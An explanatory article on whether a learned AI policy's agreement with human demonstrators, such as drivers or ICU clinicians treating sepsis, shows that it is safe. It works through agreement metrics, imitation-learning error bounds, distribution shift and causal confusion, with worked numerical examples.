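# Does agreement with human demonstrators show that a learned AI policy is safe?

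## What does it mean to check a policy against its demonstrators?

Many AI systems learn to act from records of people acting. Car companies record human drivers, hospitals record what doctors prescribe, and engineers train models on those records to do similar jobs. Before such a model makes decisions, its builders usually compare its choices with those in the records. If it would have braked where the driver braked, or ordered the dose the doctor ordered, they take the match as a good sign. How good a sign it is depends on what they measured and what they mean by "safe".

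### Learning to act from records

A policy is a rule, usually a trained model, that maps what a system observes to the action it takes. Its demonstrators are the people whose recorded actions it learns from or is compared with. They need not be experts. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one drive or one patient's stay.

Driving is the simplest example. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats PilotNet, a system from 2016, as the modern reference point for steering from a camera. Its engineers trained a neural network on human demonstrations to turn an image of the road into a steering command. This is behavioural cloning, a form of supervised learning in which the model predicts the demonstrator's recorded action. The network learns what drivers did but not why. At a junction, the same image can precede a left or a right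 turn, depending on where the driver was going, so later systems also give the network the navigation command.

The standard hospital example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and researchers often sort the doses into a grid of 25 combinations. Behavioural cloning would predict which combination the doctor chose. In offline reinforcement learning, the researcher instead defines a reward, for instance +100 if the patient survives and −100 if the patient dies, and the algorithm uses stored records alone to search for the policy that would collect the most reward. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) explains that researchers rely on stored records because trying a policy out on patients is infeasible or even unethical. As a result,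 the algorithm has no data on what would have happened under a treatment that no doctor gave.

### The measures, and what each one ignores

Agreement is how closely a policy's choices match the demonstrator's in recorded situations. The simplest measure is the match rate, the share of situations in which the two actions are the same. Every mismatch lowers the rate by the same amount, whether the policy orders slightly more fluid than the doctor did or none at all.

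Mean action error accounts for how far the policy's dose is from the doctor's. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (Romero-Hernández and Camara, 2026) divides the difference between the two doses by the largest dose on record for that drug, averages the result over four types of medication and every hour of the stay, and subtracts that average from one. The weakness of this score is that averaging can hide a large error. Suppose a stay lasts 100 hours and the policy matches the doctor perfectly, except that in one hour it proposes the maximum dose of one drug where the doctor gave none. The policy still scores 1 − 1/400, or 0.9975.

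An action error also doesn't capture the reason for the action. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes records in which doctors stop vasopressors both when a patient recovers and when a dying patient moves to comfort care, with no label distinguishing the two. A policy that learns to withdraw the drug from deteriorating patients may get a good squared-error score for doing so.

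For driving, the usual measure is displacement error, the distance between the path the policy plans and the path the human drove. Researchers average it over the whole plan (average displacement error) or take it at the last point (final displacement error). An error of half a metre to the right counts the same whether it puts the car on empty road or into a cyclist. The recorded path is also only what one driver did on one occasion, so a different path that was equally safe, or safer, scores worse.

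The remaining measures compare p(a), the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in some situation, with q(a), the probability that the policy takes the same action in that situation.

- Log-loss is the average of −ln q(a) over the recorded actions. It punishes a policy for finding the human's action unlikely. It does not distinguish a policy that spreads its remaining probability over harmless alternatives from one that puts it on a lethal dose.
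- Total variation is ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of actions. All actions count equally, whatever harm they do.
- KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is Σ p(a) ln[p(a)/q(a)], which equals the log-loss minus the part that comes from the demonstrator's own variability. It is lopsided: it becomes infinite if the policy rules out something the demonstrator does, yet it barely moves if the policy occasionally does something the demonstrator never does.

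Total variation and KL divergence are hard to apply in practice because they require the doctors' probabilities of choosing each treatment, and hospital records show only the one treatment each patient received at each moment. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) estimates those probabilities by behavioural cloning over the 25 treatment combinations. The learned policy is therefore compared with a model of the clinicians, which has its own errors.

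An invented example shows how widely the measures can differ. In one recorded situation, doctors order a small dose of fluid 80 times in 100, a large dose 15 times and no fluid 5 times. Three policies each choose what to order in that situation, independently of the doctor on duty.

| Policy | Match rate | Total variation | Log-loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always orders the small dose | 0.80 | 0.20 | infinite | infinite |
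| Orders in the same proportions as the doctors | 0.665 | 0 | 0.613 | 0 |
| Same proportions 99 times in 100, otherwise a tenfold overdose | 0.658 | 0.01 | 0.623 | 0.01 |

The exact copy of the doctors matches them only 66.5% of the time (0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05²), because two people who choose each action at the same rates will still often choose differently for the same patient. The policy that always picks the most common action has the highest match rate possible here. But it never orders the large dose, and some of the fifteen patients in a hundred who got that dose from the doctors may have needed it for a reason that the doctor saw but that was not recorded.

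The overdosing policy is the least safe of the three, yet it matches the doctors almost perfectly by total variation and KL divergence. A patient who needs eighteen such decisions has about a one-in-six chance of at least one overdose under this policy. Taking the KL divergence in the other direction, from policy to doctors, would reveal the problem, because it becomes infinite whenever the policy does something that no doctor does. Whether a researcher detects the overdoses can therefore depend on the choice of formula and, for KL divergence, on its direction.

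Measures of agreement can also conflict in real results. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, compared two versions of an offline reinforcement learning method on sepsis records. The standard version matched clinicians more often, 68.68% against 64.16%, but the modified version had the lower KL divergence, 0.0052 against 0.0057. The KL gap is too small to support much of a conclusion. Still, which version was closer to the clinicians depended on the measure, even for two closely related policies on one dataset.

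### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

All of these scores normally come from open-loop evaluation. The policy receives a recorded situation and proposes an action, and a program scores the proposal. The next situation also comes from the recording, so it follows from the human's action rather than the policy's. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy's action is carried out, in a simulator or in reality, and affects the situations the policy faces next.

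A driving policy might steer slightly too far left at each step. In an open-loop test, the next recorded image still shows the car in the middle of its lane, because the human driver kept it there. In a closed-loop test, the car is now further left, and its camera shows a view of the road that few drivers in the records had. This difference between the recorded situations and those the policy meets when it acts is called distribution shift, and it lets small errors compound. It also makes agreement hard to define, because where no human drove, there is no recorded action to compare with the policy's.

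According to Guan and colleagues, replaying logs measures at scale how faithfully a policy imitates its demonstrators, but cannot by itself show whether the policy recovers from its own mistakes or copes with road users who react to it. They say closed-loop simulation can test both, but only to the extent that the simulator resembles real streets. Some benchmarks fall between the two. NAVSIM, for example, scores planned paths on real sensor recordings for safety and progress, but the surrounding traffic does not respond to the car.

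Medicine has fewer options. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) recommends moving from replay and simulation through silent deployment to limited use and controlled trials, as the risk permits. In a silent deployment, the system runs on live patients but nobody acts on its advice, so it is tested on new patients without showing how following that advice would affect them.

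### Safety, success and average reward

A policy that acts on or near people is safe if the probability of serious harm is low. Safety is different from task success, since a car can run a red light and still arrive on time, and a car that never leaves the garage is very safe but completes no trips.

Safety also differs from a high average reward. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, give the example of a treatment that helps 60% of a group and harms the other 40% by the same amount. The average effect is positive, so a policy that maximises the average treats everybody, including the 40% it harms. Jin and Egami instead cap the probability that a person ends up worse off than without treatment. Their cap covers any worsening in a yes-or-no outcome. A definition based on serious harm also needs a severity threshold, but both approaches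 limit a probability of harm.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained language-model agents to question simulated patients, with a penalty for each question, before committing to a clinical action. When only the final outcome earned reward, training often raised average performance while the agents committed too early and failed on rare high-risk cases. The held-out diagnostic set contained only two high-risk cases, too few to estimate the size of the effect there. The mechanism is plausible, though, because rare cases contribute little to an average. Agreement scores are also averages, so they can hide the same failures.

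Some researchers build the comparison with humans into their definition of safety. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports a simulation experiment in which the "unsafe" recommendations were designed to be ones that most clinicians would find inappropriate, and an independent panel of intensive-care doctors validated them. This is a sensible way to build an experiment, because sepsis treatment has no settled right answer. As a general definition, it would make the question of whether agreement with doctors shows safety circular, since a policy that did what most doctors do could hardly count as unsafe.

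### Two claims that agreement is asked to support

Two different arguments start from comparing a policy with its demonstrators. The likeness claim is that the policy is safe because it acts as the demonstrators did. The outcome claim is that the policy is good because demonstrators who happened to act as it advises had good outcomes. The two claims are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

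The likeness claim uses the demonstrators' safety record as evidence that the policy is safe. It requires high agreement, and at best it shows that the policy is about as safe as the people it copies. The outcome claim compares concordant patients, who received the treatment the policy would have advised, with discordant patients, who did not. This comparison is possible only if the doctors sometimes disagreed with the policy, since otherwise there would be no discordant patients.

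Off-policy evaluation estimates how a policy would perform from data produced by other decision-makers, so much of it includes a claim about outcomes. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) estimated the value of an AI's advice by giving more weight to periods when the doctors' decisions matched its recommendations. Results of this general kind can look impressive. *ABC'S of AI* discusses a 2025 study of more than 14,000 patients that projected lower mortality, with an odds ratio of 0.81, if a model had chosen when to start the drug vasopressin.

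Romero-Hernández and Camara's sedation study illustrates the difference between agreement with clinicians and safety. Using 47,144 intensive-care stays, they trained one policy to reduce pain and another to reduce both pain and deaths up to 30 days after discharge. Both policies agreed closely with clinicians on average, so both would have passed a check based on agreement. Yet among the test patients, mortality was higher where clinicians had acted more like the pain-only policy (a rank correlation of 0.119) and lower where they had acted more like the joint policy (−0.316).

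Neither figure shows that following a policy would cause or prevent deaths. The pain-only policy tended to reproduce doses typical of patients with many other illnesses, so agreement with it may partly reflect which patients were already sickest, a bias known as confounding by indication. The claims can also conflict in the opposite direction. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) note that learned sepsis policies are associated with lower mortality in retrospective measures, while studies with clinicians suggest that the recommendations are often spurious.

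### Why people use the check anyway

Agreement is easy to check because the records already exist, and anyone with the same data can repeat the calculation. The check exposes nobody to risk, which matters a great deal in a hospital. A new policy has no track record, but there are figures for how often human drivers crash and how often patients with sepsis die under human care, so a policy's resemblance to its demonstrators has some value.

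In the most defensible version of the case, Zhao argues that distance from past practice indicates how much of a proposed treatment policy remains untested. Offline study can then rule out policies with poor support in the data before any patient is treated under them. Large disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but the overdosing policy shows that small disagreement does not establish that a policy is safe.

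Current work often uses this check as more than a warning. Pérez-Roig and colleagues (2026) use agreement with clinicians as a reliability check on a sepsis policy. *Black Box to Bedside* reports, as a headline result, that adding a behavioural-cloning term to training raised clinician agreement from 0.231 to 0.906 without lowering the policy's estimated value. *Leveraging transformer-based artificial intelligence for enhanced anesthetic decision-making in orthopedic surgery* includes small deviations from the doses actually given in its evaluation of "safety and acceptability". Wanjari likewise lists deviation from the clinicians' doses under the heading "Safety". By that measure, a policy that saved more patients by dosing differently would score as less safe than one that copied the clinicians' doses, including their mistakes.

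## When does agreement guarantee safety?

A policy that behaves enough like its demonstrators is provably almost as safe as they are. Suppose the total variation distance between the demonstrators' distribution over trajectories and that of the policy acting on its own is at most δ. Then the probability of any event is at most δ higher under the policy than under the demonstrators, because total variation is the largest such difference. An event can be any outcome of a trajectory, such as a car hitting a pedestrian or a patient receiving a lethal dose. With δ = 0.001, the policy causes on average at most one more catastrophe per thousand runs than people do. The bound covers every event, so nobody has to list the possible catastrophes beforehand or decide how bad each would be.

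Finding δ is difficult because an agreement check compares single decisions in recorded situations, while δ compares whole runs, including runs in which the policy has made every decision from the start.

### From single decisions to whole runs

Suppose a run consists of T decisions. Let ε be the total variation distance between the policy's choice and the demonstrator's, averaged over the situations the demonstrator meets. Then δ is at most Tε. To see why, imagine two copies of a run, one with the demonstrator acting and one with the policy. Both have the same starting point and the same chance events, such as traffic or the response to a drug.

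1. As long as the two have chosen the same actions, they are in the same situation, and it is one that the demonstrator reaches.
2. In that situation, it is possible to pair up their random choices so that they differ with a probability equal to the total variation, and no higher.
3. The probability that they differ for the first time at step t is therefore at most the average total variation at step t.
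4. Adding up the T steps, the probability that they ever differ is at most Tε.
5. If they never differ, the two trajectories are identical, and a catastrophe happens in both or in neither. Only runs that split can add catastrophes, and those have a probability of at most Tε.

If demonstrators always act the same way in the same situation, ε equals the mismatch rate (one minus the match rate). If they vary, the mismatch rate is still an upper limit on ε, but it is often too high to be useful.

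If the demonstrators are consistent, a policy with ε = 0.0001 disagrees with them once in ten thousand decisions. With T = 100, the bound is 0.01. If people cause a catastrophe once in a million runs, the policy could cause one in every hundred runs, about ten thousand times the human rate, and still satisfy the bound. With ε = 0.01 the bound is 1, which rules out nothing because no probability exceeds 1. The 68.68% match rate in Wanjari's sepsis study would give an upper limit of 0.31 on ε, so the bound would rule out nothing for runs of four or more decisions.

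To guarantee that the policy at most doubles the human rate of one in a million, ε would have to be 0.00000001. A tester who saw no mismatches in n independent decisions could be 95% confident that the mismatch rate was below about 3/n, so confirming an ε this low would take about 300 million decisions with no mismatches. Even more would be needed in practice because decisions within one drive are not independent. The test data would also need to include the rare emergencies in which a catastrophe is most likely.

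The bound is pessimistic for a policy whose disagreements are usually harmless. But for the overdosing policy described earlier, the bound over eighteen decisions is 0.18 (18 × 0.01), close to the actual one-in-six chance of an overdose. An agreement score alone is not enough to tell these two kinds of policy apart.

Step 1 of the proof also requires "the same situation" to include everything that influenced the demonstrator and affects what happens next. Suppose that in the earlier fluid example, the 15 patients in 100 who got the large dose were exactly those who needed it, but the reason they needed it wasn't recorded. The policy that orders in the same proportions as the doctors still has ε = 0 on the records, but out of every 100 patients, it withholds the large dose from about 13 who needed it (0.15 × 0.85). The guarantee doesn't apply to this policy, and the tester couldn't tell that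 from the records.

### Why cost can grow with the square of the run's length

Some harms accumulate over a run, unlike a catastrophe, which counts once. For example, a car in the wrong lane is a danger for every second it stays there. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that harm can accumulate this way under behavioural cloning and proved a limit on it. If the harm at each step is scored between 0 and 1, the policy's expected total exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εT². This follows from the proof above, because the runs split with probability at most Tε, and a split run can add at most T to the total.

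*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal way to calculate the loss that follows a policy's first mistake. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step, its first mistake comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it is lost from then on, it incurs a loss of 1 at each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the expected loss is about 37. A policy that agrees with its demonstrator 99% of the time can therefore spend, on average, more than a third of its time lost if it never recovers.

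A tighter proof could not remove the square, because some policies do reach it. Suppose a policy takes the wrong road at the first decision with probability εT, and acts perfectly in every later situation that the demonstrator reaches. Its error averaged over the T steps is still only ε. But the wrong road has no exit and costs 1 at every step, so the policy's expected total cost is (1 − εT) times the demonstrator's cost, plus εT × T. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the same expression for Ross and Bagnell's worst case. With ε = 0.0001 and T = 100, the added term, εT², is 1.

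Later proofs use similar traps. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) uses one with three states, in which the first action leads permanently to one of two branches. The demonstrator takes the better branch 90% of the time and the clone 85%, so a difference of five percentage points at one decision affects every later step. The driving example in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) assigns a penalty of 0 to the demonstrator's position, speed and lane and 1 to every other state. This is a harsh way to score driving, since a car can be safe elsewhere on the road, but a worst-case example only has to be possible.

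When a catastrophe ends the run, the relevant bound is linear, of order Tε. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019) makes the same distinction for tasks that succeed or fail only at the end, because a deviation then adds 1 to the total loss, however early it happens. Even this linear bound is discouraging for rare disasters, although people often cite the εT² result as the reason imitation is dangerous.

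### Asking the demonstrator about the learner's own mistakes

The training data in behavioural cloning don't show how to recover from the learner's mistakes, because the demonstrator doesn't make them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell address this with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The engineer trains a first policy on ordinary demonstrations and lets it act. The demonstrator then labels each situation the policy reaches with the action they would have taken. The engineer adds these labelled situations to the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined set, and repeats the process. If the car has drifted towards the verge, the next training set includes the correct way to steer back.

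*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes the effect of DAgger in a racing game. The ordinary clone failed three or four times per lap, and no amount of extra demonstration data fixed this. DAgger quickly reached almost no failures with the same number of labelled examples. The clone's errors on held-out recordings had been close to its training errors, so the usual check for overfitting did not reveal the problem. In a later project, a drone trained with DAgger flew through dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot. When it did crash, it had often dodged a tree, lost sight of it and then hit the same tree sideways while avoiding the next one. The policy had no memory of trees it could no longer see, and corrections for the situations it encountered can't supply one.

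In the improved guarantee, ε measures disagreement in the situations that the policy itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε. If a good driver could correct any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies trained along the way exceeds this limit by at most a constant. In their result, ε is the average error of the best single policy on all the situations collected, so the guarantee is weak if no policy the engineer can train fits the demonstrator's corrections.

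DAgger's guarantee is weaker for catastrophes. If one action can do permanent damage that the demonstrator can't repair, u may be as large as T, and the limit is then εT² again. The leftover constant is negligible when a run's total cost is in the hundreds, but if a catastrophe has a total cost of 1, an extra cost of 1 can mean a certain catastrophe, so training has to continue for longer to make the guarantee useful. DAgger also has to let imperfect policies act to find out where they go wrong. In a racing game this causes a few virtual crashes, but on a hospital ward, whenever the policy erred, the patient would receive the wrong dose while the doctor wrote down the right one.

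Theorists have also differed in emphasis over how much a learner gains by questioning the demonstrator. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that, in the worst case, a learner that can ask questions does no better than behavioural cloning. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) constructs a favourable case in which the learner can recover from some situations but not from one failure. The number of recorded runs that cloning needs in this case grows with the number of recoverable situations, while a learner with recorded runs and at most three answers from the demonstrator reaches the same standard. The two results are compatible, since questions are valuable when recovery is possible and the recorded runs don't show how to do it.

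### When a longer run need not be worse

Often the engineer has only recorded demonstrations and no expert to ask. In that case, the Tε argument adds up the errors from single decisions. Training on log-loss allows a different argument that applies to the whole run at once.

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of each action and each response from the environment. The environment's probabilities are the same whoever acts, so they cancel when one compares two policies on the same recorded run. Only the action probabilities remain, and the negative logarithm of their product is the sum of the log-losses. The policy with the lowest log-loss therefore also makes the recorded runs, taken as wholes, most probable. According to Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, a low log-loss controls the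 distance between the learned policy's and the demonstrator's distributions of whole runs, and the guarantee may then be no weaker for longer runs.

Suppose the engineer uses maximum likelihood to choose among M candidate policies, one of which is exactly the demonstrator's, based on n independent recorded runs. The standard calculation shows that, with probability at least 1 − η, the squared Hellinger distance between the learned policy's distribution of runs and the demonstrator's (the sum of (√P − √Q)² over all possible runs) is at most 2 ln(M/η)/n. T does not appear in this bound. δ is no larger than the bound if the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, and no larger than its square root if the demonstrator varies.

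For a million candidate policies and η = 0.05, about 3,400 runs give δ = 0.01 with a consistent demonstrator, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. With a variable demonstrator, the number rises to about 336,000. To bring δ down to one in a million, the engineer needs 34 million runs with a consistent demonstrator and 34 trillion with a variable one. So log-loss can remove the penalty for long runs, but for an event that occurs once in N runs, the engineer still needs many more than N recorded runs.

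The conditions are also demanding. The set of candidates must not grow with T, which is reasonable if the same network makes every decision. It must also contain the demonstrator's true policy. This assumption is called realizability, and Bagnell considers it generally far too strict. A million candidates is also very few. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that the formula needs over 22 billion runs to bring δ below 1. Real networks learn from far fewer runs, so this crude count exaggerates the difficulty. But success on typical runs does not prove what happens in one run in a million, and the formula can provide a proof only with more runs than anyone has.

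### Continuous actions

The guarantees so far work best when the policy chooses among a few distinct actions. A steering angle or a motor force can take any value in a range. If the demonstrator steers 12.00 degrees and the policy steers 12.01, their actions never match and the total variation is 1, although the difference may be harmless. Simchowitz and colleagues show that more data doesn't solve this. In their example, a learner can estimate a smooth function from n perfect samples with an average error of about 1/n, yet its expected mismatch rate is still 1. The conditions of the earlier guarantees therefore can't be met, and one has to measure the distance between actions instead. An engineer could round the actions into bins, but rounding introduces a small error that can grow.

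A one-dimensional example from their paper shows how errors grow. Let x be a vehicle's distance from where it should be. At every step, the system multiplies x by a fixed factor, either 1.1 or −1.1, and the policy then adds a correction. The demonstrator knows the factor and keeps x at zero, so the recordings contain no deviations from which to infer the sign. A smooth policy will respond to a small deviation with a correction of roughly kx. The deviation is then multiplied by 1.1 + k in one case and by −1.1 + k in the other, and whatever k is, one of these has a size of at least 1.1. After 100 steps, an error of a tenth of a millimetre can become 1.4 metres, even if the policy copied every recorded action almost perfectly.

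That result is perhaps unsurprising, because the system is unstable by itself. The main theorem of Simchowitz and colleagues is more surprising, because it concerns systems in which disturbances die away, both when nobody acts and when the demonstrator does. In some tasks of this kind, every smooth policy whose randomness doesn't depend on the situation can make an error in action that, after T steps, grows like 1.05^T times the best achievable error on the demonstrator's data, up to a ceiling. That factor is 131 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200. The learner's attempt to copy the demonstrator makes the system unstable. For systems that may be unstable without control, the factor can be 2^T, which passes a million at 20 steps, and no method that learns from the recordings alone avoids it. Both results apply to offline reinforcement learning, even when the algorithm is given the reward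 function.

The theorems prove that such tasks exist, but not that an ordinary robot arm is one of them. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated their hard case to test common methods. During a single training run of behavioural cloning, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell while its performance when controlling the system got worse. An engineer who used agreement to decide when to stop training would have picked one of the worse versions. Random noise did better than every learned policy in this simulation, because the system settled down when nothing systematically disturbed it.

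Action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time, removed the exponential growth in error in the simulation because the stable system could settle during each chunk. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behavioural cloning works if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the usual path, the policies are smooth and the demonstrator's responses correct disturbances. The error in action then grows only in proportion to T. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) creates this spread by adding random noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, so that the data include small deviations and the responses to them. On that analysis, there is no need to question the demonstrator repeatedly. However, the noise has to be planned before the recordings are made, and it would be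 unacceptable in some settings, such as drug dosing on a ward.

### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Most of these theorems describe a learner that trains on many separate runs, as if the world restarted after each one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that no single mistake does too much harm. That assumption fails when a mistake can be irreparable, which makes trial and error a poor method in those settings.

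Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, study a learner that gets only one run, with no restarts and no separate training phase. It begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and updates the weights whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step it does the following:

1. It keeps the leading models, namely those whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of all models at least as probable. A smaller α keeps more of them.
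2. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it.
3. It chooses an action using those lowest probabilities. When the models disagree, they add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the demonstrator makes the decision instead.

In one worked example, the leading models assign one action probabilities ranging from 0.11 to 0.44, and the imitator uses the lowest, 0.11. If any leading model assigns an action zero probability, the imitator never takes that action on its own. So if the true demonstrator is among the leading models, the imitator never does anything on its own that the demonstrator would never do.

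In the toy example, a travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom leaves for good if the recommendations stop fitting their tastes. The imitator had about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 repetitions. Only three in eight steps call for a recommendation, so it asked for help on about 4% of those steps. The environment was small and simple, and the list of models included the true agent, but the imitator did become largely independent without first losing clients.

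Cohen and colleagues prove that the requests for help become rarer over time and that, with probability at least 1 − α/w, the true demonstrator always stays among the leading models, where w is its prior weight. Their final theorem shows that, if the true demonstrator stays among the leading models, the upper bound on a bad event's probability under the imitator approaches zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator does. Unlike the earlier results on cost, this theorem doesn't require a maximum on how bad an event can be.

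But the limit shrinks extremely slowly as events get rarer, because its denominator grows only with the cube of the logarithm of the event's rarity. Its numerator also contains 1/α³, which is large when α is small. With two possible actions, 100 steps, w = 0.5 and α = 0.005, all values that favour the theorem, the limit falls below 1 only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10^−9,200. It therefore places no restriction on a catastrophe that people cause once in a million runs. The true demonstrator also has a 1% chance, α/w, of dropping out of the leading models. Reducing that to one in a million means making α ten thousand times smaller, which multiplies the numerator by a trillion. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof could remove it. The design may well be much safer than the theorem can show,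 as the toy example suggests.

They acknowledge two main weaknesses. The list of models must include the true demonstrator, which they consider infeasible in many real settings, and someone must choose α without knowing w. The results about events also require that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to who chose an action. This assumption can fail, for instance if a doctor becomes less attentive because a machine makes most of the decisions. The demonstrator must also be available whenever the imitator asks, which would be difficult for a driver at motorway speed.

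### Which conditions can the records confirm?

Each guarantee is sound under its conditions. The table lists them, along with what a tester could establish from recorded data alone.

| Guarantee | Required condition | Can recorded data verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| No event is more than δ likelier under the policy | Whole runs by the policy and the demonstrator differ by at most δ | Not directly, because the records contain no runs by the policy |
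| No event is more than Tε likelier, and extra cost is at most εT² (Ross and Bagnell) | The average difference in the demonstrator's situations is ε, and the policy observes everything relevant | Partly. A large sample can limit ε, but can't rule out unrecorded reasons |
| Extra cost is about uTε (Ross and colleagues) | The demonstrator labels situations that the learner reaches, and can limit the cost of any one mistake to u | No. It takes new labels and knowledge of how recoverable mistakes are |
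| With log-loss, δ does not grow with T (Simchowitz and colleagues) | The candidate policies include the demonstrator's, and their number does not grow with T | No. A bad fit can disprove the first part, but a good fit can't prove it |
| With continuous actions, error grows only in proportion to T (Simchowitz and colleagues) | The policies are smooth, the demonstrations are well spread, and the demonstrator's responses correct disturbances | Partly. The spread is visible, but responses to unrecorded disturbances are not |
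| Events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely (Cohen and colleagues) | The models include the true demonstrator, α is small enough, help is always available, and nothing reacts to who is acting | No |

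## Why can a policy match recorded actions and still fail when it acts?

A policy that matches the records can fail in use because it drifts into situations nobody recorded, because it relies on a cue that accompanied the demonstrator's actions but did not cause them, or because the demonstrator knew something that the records leave out. Remedies for these problems can conflict, since giving the policy more inputs to supply missing information also gives it more possible misleading cues.

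### Drift into unrecorded situations

Drift begins with a small error. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a misaligned grasp, after which the robot's observations may not resemble anything in the demonstrations. The demonstrations don't show how to recover, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too. Ross and Bagnell's εT² bound is an upper limit on the harm that can build up this way, but how fast it builds up depends on the machine.

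Park, Bronars and Agrawal (2026), in *When Robots Outweigh Objects*, studied this in a simulation where a disc-shaped robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. They varied the masses of both between 0.1 and 5 kg, and tuned the controllers so that every robot moved identically when it touched nothing. An expert policy trained by trial and error did well at all these masses. For each pair of masses, they trained a clone to imitate 200 of the expert's demonstrations. The clones did best when a light robot pushed a heavy block and far worse when a heavy robot pushed a light one. The clones' errors on the training data didn't follow this pattern, so measuring those errors would not have shown which clones would fail.

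The proposed explanation is that a small aiming error disturbs the block more when the block is light relative to the robot. If the policy aims slightly wrong while the robot is touching the block, the error in the block's initial acceleration is proportional to m_r/(m_r + m_o), where m_r is the robot's mass and m_o is the block's. This fraction is 0.98 for a 5 kg robot and a 0.1 kg block, and 0.02 if the masses are swapped. The same aiming error therefore causes about fifty times as much error in the light block's acceleration, and may turn the block or push it away before the policy can correct its aim.

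More data helped only partly. The heavy robot with the light block needed 1,600 demonstrations to match what the light robot with the heavy block achieved with 100, and it still did worse with the largest dataset. A larger model can't supply the recoveries missing from the demonstrations either. A better agreement score is weak evidence that a policy will act well, because Simchowitz and colleagues proved that in some tasks a policy's error when it acts is exponentially larger than its error on the demonstrations.

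The most direct remedy is to record some recoveries. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* reports tests that did this by adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording. On a simulated running robot, enough noise helped about as much as methods that repeatedly collect new data from the expert. On a simulated humanoid, those methods could do worse than adding noise, partly because the learned policies' runs were poor.

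A policy can commit to several actions at a time without new data, but the system has to settle by itself. Many robot arms meet this condition because the policy only specifies a target position and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there. However, this controller does not steady a light block that the arm has just knocked aside.

### Cues that accompany an action without causing it

A policy can also learn the wrong reason for a correct action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. One policy receives an image of the windscreen and dashboard. Another, with the same architecture, receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the second policy brakes for pedestrians, while the first brakes only if the light is already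 on.

The useless policy can score well. In an invented example, a camera records ten frames a second, the driver brakes once a minute for three seconds, and the light turns on and off one frame after the driver presses and releases the pedal. A policy that brakes exactly when the light is on gets two frames wrong per minute: the first frame of braking and the first frame after the driver releases the pedal. It matches the driver in 598 of 600 frames, or 99.7%. When it drives by itself, it never brakes, because nobody presses the pedal first to turn on the light.

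De Haan and colleagues produced the effect in five simulated control tasks, including the video game Pong. For each task, they used the same architecture and demonstrations to train policies that could see the previous action and policies that couldn't. The games displayed this action as a small number on the screen. All the policies reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. The policies that couldn't see the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that could see it needed many more demonstrations to do so or never did. In Pong, the policy that saw the previous action had the lower held-out error but earned the lower reward, so anyone who chose between the two by agreement with the demonstrations would have picked the worse player.

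De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a study by Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Adding the car's past path to the inputs lowered a measure of the policy's prediction error on held-out data from 0.989 to 0.834. But the car covered about half the distance (145 against 269), needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3), and collided more often (6.5 times against 3.4). The collision counts varied so much that they are weak evidence on their own.

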